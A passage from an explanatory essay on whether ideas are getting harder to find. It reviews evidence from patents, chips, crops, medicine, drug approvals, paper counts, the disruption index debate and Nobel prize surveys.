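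More patents might just mean more trivial patents. Fort and colleagues also counted citations by other firms, and "breakthroughs", the top 5% of patents on a score that is higher when a patent's text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Citations per research dollar rose. Breakthroughs per dollar rose sharply with the personal computer and the internet, then fell back, but ended above their starting level.

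The study then measures how a firm's patenting changes when it spends more on research. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its spending by 10% obtained about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, it obtained nearly 5% more. Extra spending had become more effective, though a firm still had to more than double its research to double its patents. The effect of research on patenting held steady or rose over time in almost every other version of the test, including those that used the payroll of research laboratories instead of R&D spending.

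Patenting could also have become harder for every firm at once. To check this, Fort and colleagues estimated how many patents the average firm obtained in each five-year period after allowing for its research. They ran 18 versions, with different measures of patents and research, and found a clear decline in only two. One of the two, however, is the most standard version, which compares granted patents with R&D spending. (Part of that decline may be arithmetic: as the regression credits more patents to research spending, it leaves fewer for the period itself.)

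The second step, from patents to growth, did not weaken either. Between 1977 and 1982, if a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points more. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth that patents do not explain fell. After allowing for firms' patents, size and age, average growth rose until the early 1990s and then declined steadily to near its 1977–82 level.

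Fort and colleagues conclude from these results that growth, rather than ideas, has become harder to find. Their breakdown of sales growth supports this conclusion less well. Firms' patents account for between one and four percentage points of growth in each five-year period, and about a quarter of total growth over forty years. Their average contribution was two points per period before 1997 and just under three afterwards. Research spending nearly tripled over those forty years, so firms probably now get less growth from their own patents per research dollar.

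Fort and colleagues discuss this gap, noting that more research brings a firm more patents each year but does not necessarily make its stock of patents grow by a larger percentage. They may also underestimate the returns to research, because American firms increasingly manufacture abroad and the census counts only sales by their American establishments.

### Whether a patent is a constant unit of ideas

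Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. If each patent were one such idea, a tripling of research spending and a 1.5-fold rise in patents per dollar would have more than quadrupled the number of ideas a year, and growth with it. Growth stayed flat, so either something else held it back or the average patent now adds a smaller percentage to productivity than before.

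Fort and colleagues answer that the link between patents and firms' growth became stronger, whereas it would have weakened if patents had become less valuable. This is good evidence that patents are still valuable to the firms that own them, but weaker evidence about their value to everyone else. A patent can raise its owner's sales by taking customers from rivals or by stopping rivals from using an idea, and the economy as a whole may gain little from either.

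The average patent seems to have become less valuable even to its owner, judging by how far the owner's share price moves when the patent is granted. Asterisk reports this in its account of the 2025 version of the paper and takes it to mean that markets reward good inventions less than they used to. It could equally mean that the inventions are smaller.

Results also depend on whether economists count patents or measure their percentage growth. Miyagawa divides new patent applications in Japan by the existing stock of patents and finds that this rate, per unit of research effort, was 56% as high in 2006–2015 as in the previous decade. Such a rate falls as the stock grows, even if firms file the same number of patents every year. The American result might look similar on this measure. Patents per research dollar rose 1.5-fold in forty years, but the stock of patents almost certainly grew by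 more than that, in which case its growth rate per dollar fell. Fort and colleagues report that the stock's growth rate rose over the period, but it would have had to triple to keep up with research spending.

The fall in growth that patents do not explain is harder to interpret. In Romer's theory, ideas drive growth because many firms can use the same idea at once. Fort and colleagues attribute to a patent only the growth of the firm that owns it, so any benefit to other firms counts as unexplained growth, along with the effects of recessions, regulation and everything else that affects all firms. Unexplained growth would therefore fall if new ideas helped other firms less than they used to, which Fort and colleagues name as a possible cause. Ideas might help other firms less because firms guard them more closely, or because the ideas are less useful to others. The second explanation is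 close to what Bloom and colleagues mean by ideas getting harder to find.

### If the obstacle lies between ideas and growth

Good ideas raise an economy's productivity only to the extent that they spread or the firms that have them expand. Suppose one firm produces 100 units per worker and another 200, and each employs half the workforce. Average output is 150 units per worker. If the less productive firm's share of workers rises to 60%, the average drops to 140, although neither firm's productivity has changed. Asterisk cites work by Decker and colleagues that found a similar pattern in the United States, where the average firm's productivity kept growing at its old rate but less productive firms gained market share. Other work finds that firms behind the leaders in their industry have become slower to catch up.

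If the slow spread of ideas is the main obstacle, more researchers would still produce more ideas, but growth would rise only as far as other firms adopted them. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), applies this argument to AI. EIG is an American think tank where Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works. It argues that millions of AI researchers would be just what the economy needs if falling research productivity were the main constraint, but might not bring a boom if the constraint is the spread of ideas. EIG suggests several possible causes of the drag on growth, including slower diffusion from leading firms, fewer start-ups as the labour force grows more slowly, and large companies that use political connections to hold off competitors.

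The long-run outlook would also be better if obstacles of this kind, rather than increasingly hard problems, explained the fall in research productivity. If problems get harder as technology advances, each doubling of productivity takes more research than the last, indefinitely. Weak competition does not depend on the level of technology in this way. A government that restored competition could raise growth without adding researchers, and forecasters would have no reason to expect research productivity to keep falling as it has.

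But such obstacles can explain only a small part of the American decline. The evidence for slower diffusion concerns the years since about 1980, and Fort and colleagues' data begin in 1977. Research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, by a factor of about 24 by the 1980s and a further factor of only 1.7 after that.

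## Research effort behind chips, crops and medicines

Studies of single technologies avoid the problems with TFP and sales, and growth in the number of products cannot distort them. Bloom and colleagues studied computer chips, four crops and several areas of medicine, and found that research productivity fell in nearly all of them. The size of the fall varies greatly depending on which research they count.

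### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues convert this into a growth rate of 35% a year with continuous compounding (41% from one year to the next) and assume it stayed constant from 1971 to 2014. If growth slowed during those years, research productivity fell more steeply than they estimate.

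"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort on chips by adding up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world, then dividing the total by the wage of American graduates. This effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, 18 times as many researchers would have doubled the number of transistors every forty days.

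The estimated decline depends on which research is counted. Chip companies also work on other things, and semiconductors' share of Intel's patents fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weight each company's spending by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, research productivity falls 8-fold, or 4.8% a year. When they count all the research of specialised chip firms but give less weight to conglomerates and makers of memory chips, it falls 26-fold. It falls 347-fold for Intel alone and 352-fold for Intel and AMD together. A January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues estimated a 75-fold fall for the industry. The Soft Machines blog post *Physical limits and diminishing returns of innovation* finds a decline plausible but calls this way of quantifying it crude.

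The figure for Intel is weak evidence of how hard chips are to improve. In 1971 Intel was three years old and did 0.4% of the industry's research. A start-up that grows into the industry's biggest spender will multiply its research effort many times, however easy or hard its problems are. Estimates for the whole industry avoid this distortion if they include the firms that were large at the beginning, so Bloom and colleagues made sure to include companies that few people now remember, such as Fairchild.

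Nintil, a blog about science and technology, redid the calculation to see whether ideas had become harder to find or Intel had just become worse at finding them. Intel increased its research spending 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015 and AMD only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors later improved much faster. But AMD designs its chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so Nintil looked at TSMC and the equipment makers, which work on fitting more transistors into less space. Their effective number of researchers rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015.

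This implies a decline of about 10% a year, much faster than the 8-fold estimate that Nintil takes it to agree with, because it covers 20 years instead of 43. It probably exaggerates the decline, since TSMC was also a young company gaining market share. Still, Nintil was initially sceptical and concluded that no plausible choice of firms would make research productivity constant.

Guzey and colleagues try to overturn the result with four assumptions:

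1. Only semiconductor research counts, which reduces the 18-fold rise in research effort to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues also found.
2. Half of the remaining research now goes into products such as sensors and solar cells, which don't need denser transistors. This leaves a 4-fold rise.
3. The typical chip researcher has slipped from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75%, because the most talented people now go into software, and so has a quarter as many ideas. This removes the rest of the rise.
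4. Chip companies have become old and bureaucratic, which doubles the number of researchers they need for the same result. Ideas about transistors would then have become twice as easy to find.

Guzey and colleagues say they don't believe that research effort stayed constant, and offer the exercise as a test of how robust the estimate is. An engineer who had worked for two of the companies in the sample gave some support to the second assumption, telling them that much of the industry's work has nothing to do with density. For the third, they show that pay varies little with talent. Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate.

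Even after the first two assumptions correct the measure of research effort, research productivity still falls fourfold. The other two are possible reasons for that decline. If the best engineers left for Google and the remaining firms became slow, a brilliant engineer in a well-run firm might find ideas as easily as ever, but the industry would still get less progress for its money. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that the number of researchers working on Moore's law, holding quality constant, was no higher in 2005 than in 1975.

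Clancy similarly argues in What's New Under the Sun that if research has been as productive as ever but firms have turned to other goals, the share of chip research aimed at density must have fallen from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. Judging by Intel's patents, a shift that large is possible in one company, but across the industry the same kind of data explain only part of the decline.

### Crops

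For crops, Bloom and colleagues measure progress as growth in average US yields per acre, smoothed to remove the effect of weather. They count research effort in two ways. One includes only breeding and genetic modification, and the other adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. The table compares 1969 with 2009.

| Crop | Breeding only: research effort | Breeding only: research productivity | With crop protection: research effort | With crop protection: research productivity |
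|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | rose 23-fold | fell 52-fold | rose 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Soybeans | rose 23-fold | fell 19-fold | rose 7.3-fold | fell 5.8-fold |
| Wheat | rose 6.1-fold | fell 12-fold | rose 2.0-fold | fell 3.8-fold |
| Cotton | rose 11-fold | fell 3.8-fold | rose 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |

Cotton is the exception. Research effort, including crop protection, rose only 1.7-fold, while the growth rate of yields nearly tripled over the period. In corn, that rate more than halved. The results for single crops therefore depend partly on which years the comparison starts and ends with. Clancy points out that research on wheat and cotton stayed roughly constant for long periods without any slowdown in yield growth.

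Crop researchers work on more than raising yields. A pest-resistant plant may save a farmer money on pesticides without producing a bigger harvest, and a drought-resistant one helps only in dry years. If researchers increasingly work on such traits, yields understate what they achieve. Clancy argues in What's New Under the Sun that this could hardly explain the figures for corn. Research effort rose between 6-fold and 20-fold, so the share of research aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%.

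That calculation assumes that yield growth held steady. Because growth fell, the share would have to have dropped by 92% to 98%, so the reply is even stronger for corn. It is much weaker for wheat, where research effort only doubled on the broader count. If wheat yield growth had held steady, moving half of the research to other goals would have been enough to explain the apparent fall in research productivity.

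Guzey and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that weeds and pests evolve. Suppose a herbicide works for ten years before weeds become resistant to it, and researchers invent a new one every ten years. The researchers are as productive as ever, but yields stay flat because each new herbicide only replaces the last, and yields would fall if the research stopped.

### Knowledge that wears out

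Alston and Pardey, two agricultural economists, base a general objection on this kind of loss. Research adds to a stock of useful knowledge, but old knowledge loses value as pests adapt, the climate changes and better methods appear. In the two models that agricultural economists use most, research stops contributing to productivity after 35 or 50 years.

Suppose researchers add 10 units of knowledge a year and a tenth of the stock becomes useless every year. The stock grows until it reaches 100 units, when the yearly loss equals the yearly addition and productivity stops growing. Growth per researcher has then fallen to zero, even though each researcher still adds as much knowledge as before. Alston and Pardey therefore argue that a fall in growth per researcher is not evidence that researchers have become less productive or that ideas have become harder to find.

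Alston and Pardey's argument that knowledge wears out suits crops better than chips. An old wheat variety yields less once a new disease attacks it, whereas chipmakers abandon an old design because they have one with more transistors, so no progress is lost. The argument also doesn't justify more optimistic forecasts. A constant number of researchers makes slower and slower progress if ideas get harder to find, and eventually makes none if knowledge wears out, so steady growth requires ever more research in both cases.

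Alston and Pardey also present direct evidence on American wheat breeders. Farmers adopted about four new varieties a year in the 1920s, 20 to 30 a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of scientists who breed wheat has stayed at around 200 since the early 1970s, so each now produces several times as many varieties. Alston and Pardey prefer to compare the number of new varieties with the stock of past research. That ratio fell until the early 1990s, then held steady, and has risen since about 2000.

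But a new variety, like a patent, can be a large or a small improvement. Wheat yields have grown linearly for a century, so their percentage growth has slowed despite the surge in varieties. Farmers also replace varieties sooner. The average age of the wheat varieties they plant fell from 36 years in 1919 to 16 in 1960 and 9 in 2019. This may be because new varieties are much better or because old ones succumb to disease faster. If disease is the reason, breeders are developing more varieties just to maintain yields.

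Disagreement about the amount of wheat research is more troubling for Bloom and colleagues. They estimate that breeding research rose sixfold between 1969 and 2009, while Alston and Pardey find that the number of scientists stayed flat and spending rose only moderately after inflation. If Alston and Pardey's count of scientists is right, the research productivity of wheat breeders fell by about half, as yield growth did, instead of 12-fold.

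Alston and Pardey also cite Rao and colleagues' review of 492 studies, which found that the financial return on agricultural research is as high as ever. The return can stay high while research productivity falls, because a 1% rise in yields is worth more when the harvest is larger, so it can repay the cost of more researchers.

### Cancer and heart disease

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure progress by the years of life saved when fewer people die of a disease:

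years of life saved = share of deaths due to the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

If a disease causes 20% of deaths, each death shortens a life by 15 years, and the death rate from the disease falls by 2%, the gain in life is 0.2 × 15 × 0.02 = 0.06 years per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people. For all cancers together, the yearly gain peaked at more than 100 years per 1,000 people around 1990 and fell to about 60 in the 2000s.

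Nobody has good figures for research spending on each disease, so Bloom and colleagues count publications in PubMed, a database of medical literature. They count either all publications about the disease or only those that report clinical trials. The cancer figures cover 1975 to 2006, and those for heart disease cover 1968 to 2011.

| Disease | All publications: research effort | All publications: research productivity | Clinical trials: research effort | Clinical trials: research productivity |
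|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | rose 3.5-fold | fell 1.2-fold | rose 14-fold | fell 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | rose 5.9-fold | fell 8.2-fold | rose 16-fold | fell 23-fold |
| Heart disease | rose 5.1-fold | fell 5.3-fold | rose 24-fold | fell 25-fold |

For all cancers, the years of life saved per publication hardly changed overall, while the years saved per clinical trial fell by almost four-fifths. Both ratios use the same years of life saved, so the entire gap comes from whether research effort is counted in publications or trials. Neither is a good measure of that effort. Publications exaggerate its growth if scientists now publish more papers each, and trials do too if doctors now formally test treatments they would once have tried informally.

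The figures for the whole period also don't show that research productivity in medicine rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. A forecaster in 1985 would have seen cancer research becoming more productive. The later fall is steeper than the table suggests, because the table compares the end of the period with the start, not the peak.

Guzey and colleagues object that Bloom and colleagues measure progress against cancer and heart disease differently. The cancer measure is patients' five-year survival rate, which gives researchers no credit for preventing the disease. The heart disease measure is the death rate in the population, which also reflects prevention. According to a comment in the code for Bloom and colleagues' study, cancer deaths in the population rose from 1975 to the early 1990s, probably because fewer people were dying of other things first. Using those deaths would have made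 the output of cancer research negative for much of the period.

That is a reasonable motive for the change, but survival rates are also flawed, because earlier diagnosis raises five-year survival even if patients die at the same age. The heart disease figures have the opposite problem, because they count every heart attack that people avoided by giving up smoking as a gain from medical research. Errors in either direction are therefore likely, and the decline for all cancers is small enough that they could explain it.

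Guzey and colleagues also show that the measured decline in medical research productivity can become an increase. They suggest that each additional year of life expectancy takes more ideas than the last, because the risk of death climbs steeply with age. On that assumption, medical researchers produced ideas 1.2 times as fast in 2006 as in 1975. But the assumption already includes the diminishing returns in dispute. Although researchers find ideas slightly faster, each idea adds less to life expectancy, so another year still takes more researchers.

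### New drugs

Drug discovery has the longest record of decline in medicine. Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, after inflation. This amounted to roughly an 80-fold fall. They called the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with the name spelled backwards. (In Soft Machines' *Eroom’s law strikes again*, the name has come round to chips themselves.)

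Scannell and colleagues adjusted spending for inflation but not for wages, so part of the 80-fold fall reflects scientists' higher pay. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages and start in 1970. They find that the drug industry's research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. They count drugs approved each year, not the percentage growth in that number, so the objection that they expect exponential progress does not apply here.

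Scannell and colleagues proposed that drug research has become less productive partly because a new drug has to improve on all the good ones that already exist, many of which are now cheap. This obstacle grows with every successful drug. They also blamed increasingly cautious regulators, companies that hired too many people, and too much faith in laboratory methods that test huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target. Governments or companies could in principle reverse these last three.

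Approvals have since risen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 50 new drugs in 2021, 37 in 2022, 55 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025, according to RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025*. The average for those five years is about 48, roughly 25% above the average of 38 a year since 2007 in the FDA's own figures. Research productivity was therefore above its average for the period since 2007 only if research effort was less than about 25% above its own average. At its 1970 to 2014 growth rate, research effort increases by that much in four or five years.

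A count of drugs also doesn't measure how much good each one does. Half of the drugs approved in 2025 treat rare diseases, which affect fewer than 200,000 Americans each. A drug for one of these diseases counts as much as a cholesterol drug that millions of people take, though the rare disease may well be just as hard to treat.

### From these cases to research in general

Bloom and colleagues chose cases for which they could measure both the progress and the research behind it. They also considered the internal combustion engine, the speed of air travel, solar panels, the price of light and the sequencing of the human genome. For some of these, it was hard to decide which research to count. Cheaper sequencing, for example, owes a lot to faster computers. Their method needs decades of comparable figures, so it favours technologies that people have long been improving and leaves out new ones.

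Falling research productivity in chips and corn is enough to refute the theory that research productivity is constant within every product, but it does not establish the average rate of decline across all research. Guzey and colleagues point out that a similar study a century ago would have looked at mechanical gears or vacuum tubes, and could have found research productivity falling in both without foreseeing the transistor. In an interview they quote, Nicholas Bloom similarly said that single fields obviously slow down, and that what matters is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. Studies of whole economies address that question, but they face difficulties with TFP.

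Nintil also raises the puzzle of why problems should always get harder faster than the tools improve. A modern particle accelerator is far more complicated than Marie Curie's laboratory, but physicists now also have computers and materials that Curie lacked.

Annual rates of decline are also a poor way to compare technologies, which advance at very different speeds. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year in chips and by 6.2% a year in corn, including crop protection. But the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. Corn yields only roughly doubled, and by the end, raising them by 1% took 12 times as much research effort as at the start.

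## Evidence from papers, citations and prizes

Basic science has no measure of progress like transistor counts or crop yields, so people who study its progress count papers, citations and prizes. The main difficulty is telling changes in the discoveries themselves from changes in how scientists publish and cite, which have changed a great deal since 1900.

### Papers per scientist

A simple count of papers shows no sign of decline. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* reproduces figures by Wang and Barabási showing that the number of papers and the number of authors grew together throughout the twentieth century. The average author was named on about two papers a year for most of that time, and on more in recent decades.

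But most papers now have several authors, and each author is credited with the whole paper. Suppose four scientists each write one paper a year alone. If they start adding one another's names to their papers, each will be credited with four papers a year, although the group still produces only four.

Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, corrected for co-authorship. They followed 41,427 researchers who began publishing between 1900 and 1998, each for 15 years. They chose people with three initials because few scientists share both a surname and three initials. The number of papers per researcher rose, but the number of co-authors rose faster. Scientists had almost no co-authors at the start of the century, and by the end they averaged between two and seven in every discipline except the arts and humanities.

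Fanelli and Larivière then divided each researcher's papers by the average number of co-authors, so 24 papers with four authors each count as 6. By this measure, output per researcher was highest in the first half of the century and declined overall. They found a similar result when they counted only papers on which the researcher was first author, usually the person who did most of the work. Researchers who started in 1998 had about two fewer first-author papers after 15 years than those who started in 1950.

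Dividing each paper's credit among its authors is a good way to measure research productivity, because the shares add up to the total number of papers. But it exaggerates the decline if technicians and laboratory heads who were once only thanked are now listed as authors, which Fanelli and Larivière say is possible. Their sample also excludes anyone who stopped publishing within 15 years, so it describes successful careers.

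Even so, this fall is far smaller than the 41-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy. The most likely reason is that papers vary in the size of the discoveries they report. Clancy points out that scientists have to publish, so if big discoveries become rarer, they can write up small ones. The number of papers per scientist is therefore a poor measure of discovery, and AI tools that help write papers are making it less reliable.

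### How the disruption index works

The disruption index uses citations to estimate whether a paper changed the direction of its field. It is based on the idea that when a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors cite it without citing what it built on.

To calculate the index, one takes all the papers that cite either the paper or something in its reference list, usually within five years, and sorts them into three groups. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. Then

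disruption index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose ten later papers fall into these groups, with F = 6, B = 2 and R = 2. The index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. If the six had also cited the paper's references, it would be (0 − 8)/10 = −0.8. Scores run from 1 for a paper that entirely replaces its references in later citations to −1 for one that later papers always cite together with them.

An important paper can have a low score. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it replaced earlier models. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because it applied an existing theorem that people went on citing. Both papers led to Nobel prizes.

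These examples come from *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), the paper by Park, Leahey and Funk that made the index famous. They calculated it for 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010 and 3.9 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2010. The average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. The average for patents on drugs and medical technology fell by more than 90% between 1980 and 2010. Most of the decline came early, and patent scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

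Park and colleagues also looked at the words in titles. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "associate", and the ratio of different words to total words fell. But that ratio tends to fall as the number of titles grows, because longer texts repeat more of their words. Clancy describes work by Milojević that avoids this problem by counting the different topics in samples of a fixed size, 10,000 topics at a time. Variety by this measure rose for most of the twentieth century, slowed to a stop some time after the 1970s, and has since fallen slightly. This suggests that science has recently been slower to spread into new topics, but it doesn't support a steep decline from 1945.

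### Missing references

A paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible score as soon as anyone cites it. Later papers can't be recorded as citing its references, so B and R are both zero and the index is F/F = 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that such records account for most of the decline.

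Holst and colleagues found that a bug in plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 from two of Park and colleagues' graphs, though the averages still included them. Removing these records almost eliminated the decline for papers and considerably reduced it for patents. Holst and colleagues also checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references. They found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references, which the databases had failed to record.

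A few such errors can change the average a great deal. Suppose the typical paper has always scored 0.05, but a fifth of the records from 1950 have lost their references and so score 1. The average for 1950 is then 0.24. If only 2% of the records from 2010 have the same fault, the average for 2010 is about 0.07. Disruption seems to have fallen by about 70%, but only because the records have improved.

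The test on papers is less conclusive than it looks. The Web of Science data that Park and colleagues published did not show which papers lacked references, so Holst and colleagues removed every paper with a score of 1, including any whose score was correct. Their sample of 100 papers came from SciSciNet, a free database with many more such papers. The patent sample came from the same source that Park and colleagues used, so that part of the criticism is harder to answer.

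### Longer reference lists

Reference lists have grown, which pushes disruption scores towards zero even when every record is correct. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) reports that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. A longer list is more likely to include a famous paper, and later papers that cite the famous paper but not the article then count towards R.

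In the example above, adding one reference that 30 unrelated papers cite raises R from 2 to 32. The index drops from 0.4 to 4/40 = 0.1, although the paper is otherwise unchanged and the same people cite it. Petersen and colleagues give a similar example using citation rates typical of the 1980s and the 2000s, where the score drops from 0.69 to 0.45. In simulations from a companion study, *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), the distribution of scores became much more stable once journals capped the length of reference lists.

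Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for this effect. They found changes in disruption too small to matter, including a slight rise after 2005. They also cite work by Macher and colleagues, who restored citations missing from the patent data and found that disruption was increasing in several fields of information technology.

The study starts in 1995, decades after the steepest part of the measured fall, so it can't rule out an earlier decline. Scientists may also cite more because their work draws on more earlier knowledge. The index can't separate citations a paper needed from those added out of politeness.

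Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object to the whole approach. A paper can score 0.33 on the basis of three later papers, if two cite it but not its references and the third cites both, and nobody would call that a breakthrough. Using the data behind an article in *Science*, they also ranked countries by the share of their papers with a positive score. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while India had 34.3% and China 26.9%. Iraq and Nigeria may rank high only because scientists in small or poorly funded systems cite different literature. In *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors similarly argue that a high score in the social sciences often reflects relabelled ideas, missing citations, or subfields that ignore each other.

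### The reply, and the dispute in 2026

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, accepted that two graphs were wrong but defended the result. They criticized the critics' main database, SciSciNet, in which the share of papers without references is nearly three times as high as in their own database. A fifth of the records they could check were not research. These included obituaries, book reviews, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, none of which would be expected to cite anything. The critics' sample contained 100 papers, all of which SciSciNet listed without references. Web of Science included 48 of these papers and had references for 45 of them.

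Park and colleagues also reran the critics' statistical model, which treats papers without references separately, on their original data. The index still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010, and both declines are statistically significant. They compare the decline for papers with the gap between the average paper (0.040) and the average Nobel-winning paper (0.131).

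These figures support both sides. The raw average fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and by 0.48 in the social sciences, and only about a fifth of that decline remains for papers. About half of the decline in patents remains. The comparison with Nobel winners is also ambiguous. The gap between the average paper and a prizewinning one is 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, which may mean that the decline is large or that the index is a poor measure of great science.

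The two teams also disagree about a test with shuffled citations. The test reassigns citations at random but keeps each paper's number of references and citations, so any decline that remains must come from the structure of the data. Holst and colleagues found that the average score fell almost exactly as much in the shuffled data as in the real data. Park and colleagues answer that shuffling leaves R nearly unchanged, so the two declines are bound to look alike, and that a version of the index without R declines only in the real data. But hardly any paper in the shuffled data cites both another paper and its references, so this version stays close to 1 whatever else changes, and its flat trend there is weak evidence.

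*Nature* published the criticism and the reply together on 12 August 2026. The criticism had a milder title than before, in which faults in the data "can partially drive" the measured decline. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, still announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but added that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the decline remains and is large. Holst's team says it has reconstructed the original Web of Science analysis and that its criticism holds there too. Funk told *The Economist* that the reconstruction was done improperly, and the magazine left the question open.

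Park, Leahey and Funk also point to the number of studies that agree with them. They helped to write *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies, most of which report a decline. The exceptions include studies of fetal surgery and of AI research after 2014. However, most of the 105 rely on citations, and a bias in the index would affect all of those alike.

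The studies that don't rely on citations are more useful. Bowen and colleagues analysed the text of American patents and found that by 2010 their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. Other studies found that car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints also became less disruptive. The decline among prints suggests that works in any tradition become less disruptive as the tradition matures. If so, the trend may have little to do with how productive researchers are.

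### The share and the number of disruptive papers

Even if the decline is real, it concerns the average paper, while total progress depends on the number of disruptive papers. If a field publishes 1,000 highly disruptive papers out of 100,000 in one year, and 1,000 out of a million in a year some decades later, their share falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the number of breakthroughs per year stays the same.

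Park and colleagues found in 2023 that the yearly number of papers and patents with high disruption scores stayed nearly constant while total output multiplied. In a later study of 41 million papers by Wu and colleagues, the share with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers was again stable.

If the number of breakthroughs stayed constant while the number of researchers grew, research productivity still fell. If the number of researchers grew by 3% a year, it rose nearly sevenfold between 1945 and 2010, and each researcher produced about a seventh as many highly disruptive papers in 2010 as in 1945. Similarly, American economic growth stayed fairly steady while research effort multiplied.

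But the count of highly disruptive papers has the same flaws as the average. Many papers may have top scores only because their records are missing references. Longer reference lists also make any fixed threshold harder to reach, so the true number of breakthroughs may have risen. The stable count is good evidence against a collapse in science, but weaker evidence that scientific output has stayed constant.

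### Nobel prizes compared in pairs

Patrick Collison, an entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, surveyed scientists instead of relying on citations. In the survey, published in *The Atlantic* in 2018, they showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. A physicist might choose between the Compton effect, which won in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. In physics, 93 people judged 1,370 pairs, according to the blog Nanopolitan (2018).

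Collison and Nielsen scored each decade by the probability that respondents would prefer a discovery from that decade to one from another. According to Clancy's summary, physicists rated the 1910s to the 1930s, the years of the quantum revolution, most highly, and their ratings broadly declined after that. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century scored higher than those from the first, with no obvious trend within the second half.

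These scores can only rank decades against each other. They don't show how much smaller later discoveries were, and a decade can score badly just because others were exceptional.

Scientists may also favour old discoveries because they are more familiar. Physics students learn quantum mechanics early and use it throughout their careers, while a discovery from the 1980s has had less time to become part of everyone's work. This can't be the whole explanation, because chemists and biologists also learn from textbooks, and they preferred discoveries from the later half of the century.

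Each field gets only one prize a year, however many discoveries it makes, so the survey can't detect an increase in the number of good discoveries. It can still provide indirect evidence about their quality. If a field goes from 10 candidates a year to 100 and their average quality stays the same, the best of the 100 should usually beat the best of the 10. Clancy applies this argument to chemistry and medicine, where the number of scientists rose substantially between 1950 and 1980 but the winners seemed no better. But if the best discoveries are only slightly better than the rest, a tenfold increase in candidates would improve the winners too little for a survey to detect.

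Collison and Nielsen, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), explain that the survey stops at the 1980s because only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by 2018. They took this shortage as a bad sign in itself. According to Clancy, before the 1970s about 90% of the prizewinning papers in physics, chemistry and medicine were less than twenty years old when they won, but by 2015 only about half were. Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries* reports that Santo Fortunato, who led a study of these delays, suggested that science was running out of fundamental discoveries.

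A longer wait could also mean that there are more prizeworthy discoveries than prizes. If a field makes two such discoveries a year and the committee honours one, the backlog grows by one every year and winners wait longer. Clancy doubts that the committee works through a backlog, since it still honours recent work that it considers important enough. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won in 2020 for a gene-editing method less than ten years old. But a committee can honour a few exceptional discoveries early and still have a long backlog. The delay is therefore much weaker evidence than the physicists' ratings, which a backlog wouldn't obviously lower.

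### Crowded fields

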